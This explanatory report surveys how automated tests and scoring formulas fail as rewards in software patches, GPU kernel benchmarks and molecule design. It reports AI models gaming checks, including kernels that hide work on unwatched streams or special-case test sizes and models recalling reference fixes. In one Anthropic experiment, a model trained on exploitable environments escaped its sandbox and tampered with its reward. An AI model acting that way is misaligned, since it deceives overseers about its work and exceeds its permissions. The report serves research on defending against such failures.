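METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers how often they would accept patches that pass automated tests. Its March 2026 study used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems screened by software engineers. Four maintainers reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the problems. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. Of the patches they reviewed, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

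The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, where many open-source projects manage their code, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each rejection.

Maintainers' decisions about patches are partly a matter of taste, so METR also had the maintainers review 47 human patches that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model with accepted patches for 34% of problems would score 50%.

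After this adjustment, the models' maintainer scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The table shows how the gap depends on the method.

| Verdict compared with the tests | Average gap (percentage points) |
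|---|---|
| Merge decision, unadjusted | 34.9 |
| Merge decision, adjusted | 24.2 |
| Adjusted, only models that led the field at release | 20.6 |
| Adjusted, scikit-learn only | 18.3 |
| Adjusted, Sphinx only | 23.3 |
| Patch rated over 80% of the way to mergeable, unadjusted | 23.8 |

The adjusted and unadjusted gaps together imply that the models passed the tests on a little under 60% of the problems. Maintainers would have merged a patch for a little under a quarter of all the problems, or about a third after the adjustment.

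The gap between the maintainers' judgments and the test results remained when METR used a standard that allowed for minor flaws. The maintainers approved 68% of the human patches, but rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. By that standard, the models scored about half as high as they did on the tests.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the fault or had bugs of their own, and some fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch much of the wrong behaviour, and an engineer from outside the project could write many of them. Tests for verbosity and disregard for conventions are harder to write.

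Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also varied between models. They accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of the newer model's test-passing patches failed at the basic task. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually revises after getting comments, and METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the remaining problems. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, even though a real pull request would often need them. The human patches in the sample changed only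 about 17 lines on average, so the results may not apply to large changes.

The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Later models may do better. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it could be in either direction.

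The study measures the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments, but does not show that training on tests caused it. A model may write verbose code because it learned from verbose code, or because nobody told it the project's conventions. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would have to train copies of one model with different rewards and have maintainers review their code blind. Claude Sonnet 4.5's better code quality counts against the idea that training on tests steadily makes code worse, though Anthropic may have rewarded quality separately.

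### Stronger tests and code already in use

More thorough tests also reject patches that the standard ones accept. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) reports that a stronger set of tests rejects 2,682 (18.6%) of 14,446 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests, written by 39 agents. The rejected patches fail because of their behaviour rather than their readability. Some may still be acceptable, because the stronger tests may require more than the issue does.

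In the paper, three Claude 5.5 models also reviewed 90 patches. All three accepted fewer plausible but wrong patches at high effort than at low effort. A model reviewer can therefore catch some of what the tests miss, although Claude Opus 5.5 was more likely to accept a wrong patch when it recalled the project's original fix.

Maintainers also miss faults in patches. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that coding agents wrote to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or slowed the main workload. Nearly half of the patches changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. Timing the patches would have exposed the missing gains, but a reward for measured speed has its own faults.

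Evidence from everyday use is more favourable to the agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests by people and five coding agents for 90 days. Projects undid changes by OpenAI's Codex at about half the rate of human changes, and changes by Devin at about 1.3 times the human rate. The rates for Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ measurably from the human rate. Files edited by Claude Code also needed less later work, relative to the size of the change, than files edited by people.

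But someone had chosen to merge every one of these pull requests, so review had already removed many of the worst. Agents' merged patches can hold up well even if half of the patches that pass the tests are unacceptable. Training that relies on tests alone has no such review, so it rewards the unacceptable patches too.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 of the problems (59.4%).

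In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests enforced an implementation detail that the description left open. In one example, pylint, a tool that analyses Python code, ignored type hints when it drew diagrams. The human patch added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. A model can solve the problem correctly, give its function a different name, and fail with an import error before any test runs.

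In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention. For example, a patch to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues. The model receives the text of only one, but the tests cover all three.

OpenAI picked problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, and the rest may include more. Three engineers had independently reviewed each problem before it entered the set, so even practitioners who were looking for such flaws missed many of them.

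METR found this fault much less often. When its maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 issues. The sample is small, but the two results are compatible, because a test that would reject some correct patches doesn't change the outcome for a patch that is wrong anyway.

A model can still pass an unfair test if it has memorised the original patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require an `edit_only` parameter that the description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions that Django, the web framework, may have added that parameter in about version 4.1. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of problems.

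During training, an unfair test would reward recall and lucky guesses. If 16 attempts all fix the fault but only one happens to use the name the test requires, the update strongly reinforces that one and makes the other 15 correct patches less likely. The update reinforced the rare story with the rewarded word in the same way.

### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, which has larger tasks. Scale Labs puts the average reference solution at 107 lines across four files. According to the paper *SWE-Bench Pro*, a professional software engineer reviewed every problem, clarified the description, removed ambiguous tests and confirmed that it was solvable.

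Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. In a parallel review, five engineers looked at each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken.

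Some tests were too strict, and others checked too little. Some task descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced, or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project, where the description specified a single space and the hidden test expected two.

Even so, the best pass rate on these tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If the engineers were right, only 65.9% of the tasks are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must pass broken tasks that make up at least 14.4% of the benchmark. In 9.4% of tasks, the engineers said the main fault was that the tests checked too little and could pass an incomplete patch. Even if the model passed all of these, it must also have passed at least another 5% of tasks, in which the requirements were missing, misleading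 or needlessly specific.

Some of these passes could come from good guesses based on the surrounding code, and others from copying. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June because some models took the solution from a project's change history.

Both audits probably undercount lenient tests. The February audit covered only problems that o3 often failed, and the July filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which lenient tests do not produce. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, sampled 100 problems at random. Its most common finding was lenient tests, many of which barely checked the required function.

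OpenAI says some tests are strict because programmers wrote them to validate one specific change, often after a long exchange with maintainers, and not to define what any good solution must do. This can also explain why other tests are lenient, since a maintainer who has read the code can manage with fewer tests. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to build new benchmarks specifically for testing models.

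On 22 September 2026 Scale Labs announced SWE-Bench Pro V2, which it describes as cleaner and harder to game. It conceded that benchmarks built on open-source issues have real limitations, but chose to keep revising this one rather than retire it.

These audits concern benchmarks, but developers build training tasks in much the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls a test-based reward faithful only if passing the tests means that the task's intended goal was met. It describes an AI agent built to find tasks where this isn't true. The agent found it especially hard to tell whether the tests matched the instructions, because it had to work out from the code what the tests covered. Removing the tasks it marked as unclear or mismatched made the rewards more reliable without lowering performance on a standard benchmark.

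### When models train on faulty checks

In *Investigating reward hacking*, the research group EleutherAI describes runs in which it trained a model with an insecure checker and also tracked the model's score from a secure one. The difference between the two scores grew about five times more slowly than the reward. EleutherAI could not produce high rates of deliberate exploits in any run it could feasibly study.

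Much of the difference arose because the insecure checker had too few tests, so genuine but buggy solutions passed and earned the reward.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that during training, Claude Mythos Preview began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic believes the habit spread from training environments whose prompts did mention one. A maintainer would have to delete such comments, but they do not affect a test that only runs the code. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version of the model that had not yet learned the habit.

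To test what happens when faulty environments dominate training, Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic later trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model pursued high scores even by harmful means. In simulated tasks, it broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other simulated systems and tampered with its own reward function. Before this training, the model did not go nearly as far in the cybersecurity simulations, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

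This is direct evidence that the training caused the behaviour. But Anthropic chose the 80 environments for their faults, so the experiment does not show how much harm faulty environments do when they are a smaller share of training, as they usually are. In a month-long review that began in April, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its regular training for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks.

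According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, the bad behaviour spread to other graded tasks but not to ordinary requests. The model still refused when a user asked for help with a harmful plan, but could comply if the prompt presented the task as graded and the grader was clearly visible. A coding agent in a project with automated tests might be in a similar position, because it can see the tests. But the blog also cites Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer who uses GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable for everyday work. Both models have often hacked benchmarks, but in that work Nostalgebraist has seen overconfidence and false statements, not elaborate attempts to cheat.

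## GPU programs rewarded for measured speed

A GPU kernel is a small program that many parts of a GPU run at once, each on its own share of the data. Language models spend most of their computation in kernels, so faster ones make a model cheaper to train and use. Writing fast kernels takes experts a long time. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *KernelBench* that FlashAttention, a fast kernel for the central operation of most language models, appeared five years after the model design that needed it.

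Speed looks like an ideal reward for GPU programs because it ranks the ones that pass their tests, whereas tests of a software patch return only pass or fail. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) call speed a "uniquely clear reward signal" and say it let their model improve "without human expertise or domain knowledge".

KernelBench became the standard test. Its 250 tasks consist of 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task supplies reference code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the model writes a faster replacement. The original checker compares the outputs on five random inputs and then times both programs. If $t_{\text{ref}}$ and $t_{\text{new}}$ are the two running times, the natural reward is

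$$r = \begin{cases} t_{\text{ref}}/t_{\text{new}} & \text{if the outputs match} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A correct kernel that takes 2 milliseconds where PyTorch takes 6 earns a reward of 3.

### What a performance engineer knows about the clock

The program that launches a kernel puts the work in a queue and carries on without waiting for the GPU to finish. If queuing takes 0.01 milliseconds and the kernel runs for 5 milliseconds, a timer that stops when the launch returns makes the kernel look 500 times faster than it is. A GPU can also work through several queues, called streams, at once, so a timer that tracks only one stream misses work on the others.

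GPU memory keeps its contents until something overwrites them. If the checker computes the reference answer first and then reuses that memory for the new kernel's output, a kernel that does nothing can appear correct because the reference answer is still there.

The choice of test inputs matters too. ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. If every test input lies between 0 and 1, a ReLU kernel can pass by returning its input as is.

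Very small tasks also distort the comparison. *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created the benchmark, reports that dozens of the original tasks took only microseconds on an NVIDIA H100 GPU. At that scale, launching a kernel can take longer than the computation itself.

The baseline also has to be well tuned. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, one PyTorch setting sends matrix multiplications to specialised circuits, which can make them up to eight times faster with little loss of accuracy. If the baseline runs without that setting, a new kernel can beat it just by using those circuits.

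Finally, engineers can calculate a limit that no honest kernel can beat:

$$T_{\min} = \max\left(\frac{\text{arithmetic operations}}{\text{peak operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}}\right).$$

Scaling Intelligence Lab calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.029, so any measured time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. This limit catches only extreme errors, since a kernel that takes 1 millisecond could be timed at 0.2 and still pass.

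### Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels (GPU programs) for CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming platform. Language models proposed kernels, and an evolutionary procedure kept and combined the best ones without retraining the models. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that its kernels were "10—100x faster" than PyTorch's.

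Other engineers quickly tried the kernels. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the problem to a subtle bug in the code.

In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), Sakana then admitted that a flaw in how its checker handled memory had let some kernels escape the correctness check, and that the system had also found other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. A copy of the statement on the page *AI CUDA Engineer* adds that the company had strengthened its checks, was revising its paper and "deeply" apologised to readers. The memory exploit sounds like one that Scaling Intelligence Lab lists as common, in which a kernel does nothing and the checker reads the reference's answer from reused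 memory.

The size of the claimed speedup was reason for suspicion, because a kernel that does the same arithmetic as PyTorch's version can be a hundred times faster only if PyTorch's runs at no more than 1% of the speed the hardware allows.

Sakana's researchers later examined KernelBench's checks. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) shows kernels that passed these checks with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and offers a stricter replacement. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes how the developers of another system had to filter out kernels that gamed the test before comparing their system with Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels.

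### CUDA-L1 and the unwatched streams

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning, with speed-up on KernelBench tasks as the reward. In their first runs, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) moved work to extra streams that the clock did not follow. The reported overall speed-up was 18×, and Li and colleagues call it entirely artificial. They found other exploits too:

| Exploit | What the checker took for granted | Li and colleagues' response |
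|---|---|---|
| Work runs on an extra stream | All the work is on the main stream | Wait for every stream before stopping the clock |
| The result is computed only when the checker compares it | A returned result is finished | Require an ordinary result that already occupies memory |
| The program shrinks the task | The program keeps the sizes it received | Forbid this in the prompt |
| The program returns a stored answer | Each run computes a new answer | Forbid this in the prompt |

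Stored answers should have failed the correctness check, but some were close enough to the right ones to fall within its tolerance.

Li and colleagues also added general defences. When a reward jumped, a second language model inspected the code, using the three most similar known exploits as examples. Each candidate ran for 30 minutes on its own GPU, in random order with the reference, because a warmed-up GPU runs faster. They accepted a speed-up above 3× only if another GPU reproduced it to within 10%. They tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs, up from five.

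Another defence was to cap rewards at 1.5 standard deviations above the average. Li and colleagues justify the number by calling a 1.5× speed-up significant, but the cap is measured in standard deviations, not speed-up. GRPO then rescales the rewards within each group, which can undo the cap. A single false speed-up among 16 otherwise equal attempts still gets as large an advantage as the rare story with the rewarded word did. The cap is more useful when the honest attempts differ, because it stops one huge reward from hiding the differences between them.

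After the repairs, the average speed-up was 3.12× and the median was 1.42×. Some large gains were real, so a checker that rejected every surprising speed-up would have rejected valid improvements. One task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference performed a full matrix multiplication, while the trained model's version multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the corresponding diagonal entry and ran 64 times faster.

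Li and colleagues write that nobody can anticipate such exploits before training. Someone could probably have anticipated the extra streams, since streams are a standard feature of GPU programming, but the claim may be true of some of the others.

### Tighter checks

The Scaling Intelligence Lab resized KernelBench's simpler tasks so that they take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The update also repairs faulty tasks and lets users draw test inputs from a wider range of distributions. METR had earlier excluded 43 tasks, including some whose answer was always the same constant and others whose outputs were small enough to fall within the checker's tolerance.

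A tolerance can be too strict. *The FM Agent* (2025) reduced the permitted error from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ to suit real use. But a parallel program adds numbers in a different order from the reference, which changes the rounding. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, argue that $10^{-4}$ therefore rejects valid kernels, and they allow $10^{-3}$. With the stricter limit, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, while its average speed-up rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The average rose because the tasks removed by the stricter limit were mostly ones on which its kernels were slow.

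NVIDIA's engineers built a benchmark around the hardware limit. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, score a kernel by

$$S = \frac{T_b - T_{\min}}{(T_k - T_{\min}) + (T_b - T_{\min})},$$

where $T_k$ is the kernel's running time and $T_b$ that of an optimised baseline. Matching the baseline scores 0.5 and reaching the limit scores 1. If a kernel appears to beat the limit, the engineers check both the kernel and their calculation. Speed-up over PyTorch turned out to say almost nothing about how close a kernel came to the limit (a correlation of 0.10).

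Their checker fixes the GPU's clock speed, clears its cache before every timed run, and supplies copies of the inputs at new memory addresses. It also checks that the submitted program hasn't altered the timing functions. A language model reads each submission for subtler tricks, and people review any kernel that might become a new baseline. The checker still bans extra streams altogether, which also rules out some legitimate optimisations.

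### Exploits in 2026

Exploits have persisted. Lin and colleagues ran AI agents on all 235 of their problems and flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports six kinds of exploit during reinforcement learning, such as writing a kernel and never using it. *CANN Bench* (2026), which covers Ascend chips rather than GPUs, includes defences against similar tricks in the benchmark's specification. The Scaling Intelligence Lab says that new exploits appear after each repair and are often harder to detect.

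Zhang and colleagues tested seven leading models on KernelBench in May 2026. For the ReLU task, GPT-5.5 wrote a program that returned the input unchanged if it had exactly the test's dimensions, for a reported speed-up of 374×. The prompt had shown the model how the checker generated its inputs, which made this shortcut easy to find. For any other size the program ran a proper kernel, so testing with different sizes would not have exposed the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the sizes and multiplied the values by 3, 0.01 and −1.

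With these extra inputs and a properly tuned PyTorch baseline, GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average. No model averaged above 1× at any level of difficulty. For sequences of operations, the tuned baseline lowered GPT-5.5's figure from 1.67× to 0.88×, and the extra inputs lowered it only slightly further, to 0.85×, so much of the false progress came from the poorly tuned baseline rather than from any trick by the model. CUDA-L1's 3.12× speed-up may be inflated in the same way, because its main comparison used KernelBench's default reference code.

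The models can still write faster kernels. GPT-5.5 averaged a 1.63× speedup on sequences of operations in a lower-precision format, for which PyTorch uses the specialised circuits by default.

Zhang and colleagues then had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch. Both reviewers flagged the same six. Zhang and colleagues cleared two that had been flagged only for hard-coding a dimension, a normal way to make a kernel fast, and counted the other four as exploits. One of the four used the wrong labels, but its output was an average over about a billion random entries, so the result was nearly the same. One reviewer alone flagged eight more kernels, which Zhang and colleagues say use incorrect algebra whose results stayed within the tolerance. At least 12 of the 453 (2.6%) therefore passed without doing the required computation.

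### Knowledge that fits into code

Engineers and outsiders agree that the main aim is to get the same answer in less time. The original checkers failed mostly because their designers overlooked ways the measurement could go wrong. For example, a timer can miss work on one of the GPU's streams. Once someone knows this, they can write a few lines of code that make the timer wait for every stream, and later training runs can all reuse those lines without an engineer present. A lawyer who knows that a liability clause is unsuitable for a particular deal has no comparable test to pass on.

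Expertise in GPUs was not enough to prevent the mistakes. Christopher Ré, who co-wrote KernelBench, had also co-written the FlashAttention paper. Ordinary timing methods don't guard against a kernel that does some of its work outside the timed period, because an engineer timing her own kernel wants an accurate measurement. An optimiser, however, is rewarded for any error that makes a kernel look faster. People who write checkers therefore also need to know how measurements fail when such errors are rewarded, and engineers learned much of this by reading what the models produced.

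Some omissions concerned quality. KernelBench never measured memory use, and 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues warn that a kernel that doubles the speed but triples the memory may crash a system in real use. Isolated tests can also miss how a kernel behaves inside a larger program, so *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each one within a complete AI framework. An engineer had to recognise that memory use and behaviour in a larger program matter, but both can be measured automatically.

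## Drug candidates rewarded by a scoring formula

Medicinal chemists decide which molecules a drug project should make and test. A program that designs molecules can propose thousands in one run, far more than a laboratory could make, so its checker has to be a calculation based on each molecule's structure. Some checkers are fixed formulas. Others are statistical models trained on past experiments to predict, for example, whether a molecule will block a certain protein.

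*Optimization of Molecules via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Kearnes and colleagues, 2018) describes MolDQN, a program that builds a molecule through a series of small edits. At each step it can add an atom, add or strengthen a bond, weaken or remove a bond, or leave the molecule unchanged. The software rules out edits that would give an atom too many bonds. Each edit earns a reward, with later rewards counting more, and a neural network learns which edit leads to the highest total. Other programs generate molecules as lines of text, in which "CCO" stands for ethanol, or by altering and combining the best molecules found so far.

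### A formula that rewards wax

For several years, researchers compared such programs by a score called penalised logP. A compound's logP is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of its concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, to its concentration in water when it is mixed with both. A compound with a logP of 3 is therefore 1,000 times more concentrated in the octanol. A drug needs some solubility in fat to pass through cell membranes, but too much makes it hard to dissolve in water and prone to stick to proteins other than its target. Chemists therefore want a logP in a middle range, and a common rule of thumb for drugs taken by mouth sets the upper limit at 5.

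*Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula as

$$\text{penalised } \log P = \log P - SA - n_{\text{cycles}},$$

where $SA$ estimates how hard the molecule is to make, from 1 (easy) to 10 (very hard), and $n_{\text{cycles}}$ counts large rings, usually those with more than six atoms.

Programs estimate logP by adding up a contribution from each atom. In the usual method, which Scott Wildman and Gordon Crippen published in 1999, a carbon atom in a plain chain contributes 0.1441 and each hydrogen attached to it 0.1230. Each CH₂ link therefore adds $0.1441 + 2 \times 0.1230 = 0.3901$. The CH₃ group at each end adds 0.5131, so a straight chain of $n$ carbons has an estimated logP of

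$$2 \times 0.5131 + 0.3901\,(n-2).$$

| Carbons in the chain | Estimated logP | Concentration in octanol relative to water |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1 | 14,000 times |
| 20 | 8.0 | 110 million times |
| 38 | 15.1 | about a million billion times |

A molecule with a logP of 3, a difficulty score of 3 and no large rings has a penalised logP of 0. The 38-carbon chain, which also has no rings, would score 5.1 even with the worst possible difficulty score. A chemist would see at once that this chain, a type found in candle wax, is not a drug, because it has no features that would make it bind to one protein rather than another.

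The formula rewards fat solubility without limit, although chemists want a moderate amount, and it does not measure whether a molecule affects a disease. A more accurate estimate of logP would not help, because wax does dissolve far better in oil than in water.

Zhou and colleagues allowed MolDQN 38 edits and found that the best policy was "adding carbon atoms wherever possible". They also tested the programs on QED, a score from 0 to 1 that estimates how closely a molecule's basic properties resemble those of existing drugs. The table shows the highest scores.

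| Method | Penalised logP | QED |
|---|---|---|
| Random edits | −3.99 | 0.64 |
| Highest-scoring edit at every step, with no learning | 11.41 | 0.39 |
| JT-VAE | 5.30 | 0.925 |
| GCPN | 7.98 | 0.948 |
| MolDQN | 11.84 | 0.948 |

A rule that learns nothing therefore beat two published models, JT-VAE and GCPN, on penalised logP. Both models had first trained on existing molecules, which probably kept them away from the exploit. On QED the same rule did worse than random edits, because a good QED score requires balancing several properties.

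Zhou and colleagues, some of whom worked in Stanford's chemistry department, called logP a "broken" metric, fit only for a sanity check, and described their own top-scoring molecules as obviously not drug-like. They suggested limiting the number of atoms or aiming for a range of logP. Other researchers kept using the target. *GraphDF* (2021) reports its three best penalised logP scores, as earlier papers had. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Molecular Design* (2023) compares a new program's best score of 7.12 with MolDQN's 11.84 and treats the lower score as a success, because the new program had avoided the carbon chains. The target probably lasted so long because each new paper needed a number to compare with the previous ones. Ignorance of chemistry can't explain it, since the warning had already been published.

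More elaborate scores can have the same weakness. Docking software estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, partly from the contacts between them. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* warns that a program rewarded for a high estimate may attach long, flexible carbon chains that touch more of the protein. The docking score goes up, but the molecule becomes harder to make and less able to cross membranes.

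### The control-model test

Drug projects often base the reward on a predictor of biological activity instead of a formula. An optimiser can then raise the score by finding molecules that are more active or molecules whose activity the predictor overestimates. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) introduces a test to distinguish the two.

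Renz and colleagues used data on three proteins that drugs target: DRD2, EGFR and JAK2. For each protein, they divided the tested molecules into two random halves with the same proportion of active ones. They then trained three random forests, each a collection of decision trees that classify a molecule as active or inactive. The score is the share of trees that classify the molecule as active. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes this procedure.

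| Predictor | Training data | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation model | First half | Supplies the reward |
| Model control | First half, with a different random seed | Shows whether gains depend on one model's quirks |
| Data control | Second half | Shows whether gains depend on one sample of molecules |

The design program receives only the reward. If its molecules have features that make them active, all three scores should rise together. If the reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9 while the data control stays near 0.3, most of the apparent gain comes from chance patterns in the first half of the data.

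Renz and colleagues ran three design programs and found that the reward kept growing while the control scores levelled off much lower and sometimes fell. They proposed stopping a run when the control scores stop rising. This requires withholding much of the data from the model that supplies the reward, which is a serious drawback when data are scarce. The EGFR set, for example, had 842 molecules, of which only 40 were active.

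Langevin and colleagues, two of whom worked at the drug company Sanofi, questioned this interpretation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close variants of those molecules, and compared the predictors before any optimisation. The predictors' scores already differed by about 0.3 on the molecules with the highest optimisation scores. In the EGFR set, even molecules with optimisation scores between 0.5 and 0.6 had data control scores below 0.2. The control scores during the design runs were no lower than expected from this initial difference.

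They conclude that the problem lies in the predictors rather than the design programs, though they accept that the programs may still exploit quirks. This resembles choosing the best of 16 drafts, where half of the winning score was error. Either way, the reward overstates how active the molecules are likely to be.

Langevin and colleagues then repeated the test with predictors that agreed from the start, and the gap mostly disappeared. They had also started the design programs from molecules like those in the predictors' data, so the better predictors may not be the only reason the gap shrank.

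But some of the new molecules were still poor. One program produced strings of tetrazoles (rings containing four nitrogen atoms) and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds. The control scores didn't reveal this because all three predictors estimate activity against the same protein. Control models can therefore help find errors in the checker, but not a criterion that all of them omit.

A chemist would ask about much more than a molecule's activity. *The Chemical Imitation Game* lists whether a laboratory can make the molecule affordably, whether the body breaks it down in a way that causes problems, whether its mechanism is plausible, and whether it is new enough to patent. Standard scores measure some of these properties poorly. In *Modular Framework for 3D Molecular Generation in Computational Chemistry Applications*, researchers inspected generated molecules, which were not drug candidates,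 and found exposed boron atoms that water could attack and rings that would be hard to make. Two common scores for ease of synthesis did not penalise these flaws.

Measures of how well a program imitates known molecules are also easy to satisfy. Hunter Heidenreich's *An Empirical Critique of Molecular Generation Evaluation* summarises another experiment by Renz and colleagues, in which AddCarbon, a generator that only inserts one carbon atom into a known molecule, achieved near-perfect scores on widely used benchmarks. The result counts as new, but its general properties hardly differ from the original's.

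### A score learned from chemists' choices

Some of what chemists know about molecules is tacit. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) tried to capture this knowledge in a learned score. Over several months, 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis compared more than 5,000 pairs of molecules, choosing the one they would rather pursue early in an imagined project. The question was deliberately vague so that they would answer quickly and by instinct.

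A neural network gave each molecule a score $s$, much as chess ratings are estimated from the results of games. The chance that a chemist prefers molecule $A$ to molecule $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 point means 73%. (In the published results the scale runs the other way, so lower scores are better.)

Agreement between chemists was 0.40 in the first trial round, with 9 chemists, and 0.32 in the second, with 14. These figures use Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters. When chemists saw the same pair twice, agreement with their own earlier choice was about 0.6 on Cohen's kappa. Some of the difference between chemists may reflect personal rules. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (2012) found that one chemist's choices depended mainly on a molecule's size and another's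 on its polarity.

Even so, the network learned to predict choices in unseen pairs better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its score rose from 0.60 after 1,000 comparisons to over 0.74 after 5,000, and it was still rising when the study ended.

The learned score correlated only weakly with existing measures. The strongest correlation, with QED, did not exceed 0.4, though Choung and colleagues had already removed molecules with very high or very low QED, which tends to weaken that correlation. Some molecules that had passed Novartis's own rule-based filters also scored badly. Choung and colleagues inspected these and found them too complex, or too flexible and crowded with chemical features. They thought it would be difficult to write explicit rules that caught all such cases. Long carbon chains, which penalised logP had rewarded, were among the fragments with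 the worst scores.

When Choung and colleagues used the learned score to guide a design program, most results looked reasonable. But the researchers had to restrain or stop the program when the scores reached the edge of the range seen in the training data. Otherwise it produced odd and sometimes invalid molecules, which they attribute to over-exploiting the score. The chemists had compared only molecules that passed several filters, so the network had no examples of how they would judge many of the stranger ones. A reward based on practitioners' judgement can therefore also fail when an optimiser moves beyond the cases they judged.

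According to Choung and colleagues, Novartis uses the score to filter large numbers of candidates. Filtering is a weaker form of optimisation than training a program to maximise the score.

### Asking the chemist again

One way to deal with strange new molecules is to show them to a chemist and revise the scoring formula. Sundin, Voronov and colleagues (2022) did this in *Human-in-the-loop assisted de novo molecular design* with REINVENT, an open-source program that writes molecules as text and uses reinforcement learning to raise their scores.

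In one experiment, the reward combined seven properties, including size and logP, a measure of fat solubility. Each property scored well inside a preferred range and badly outside it, so more fat solubility was not always better. The method learned the limits of these ranges from a chemist's verdicts of "good" or "not good". After about 100 verdicts, the program's molecules improved by that chemist's standard.

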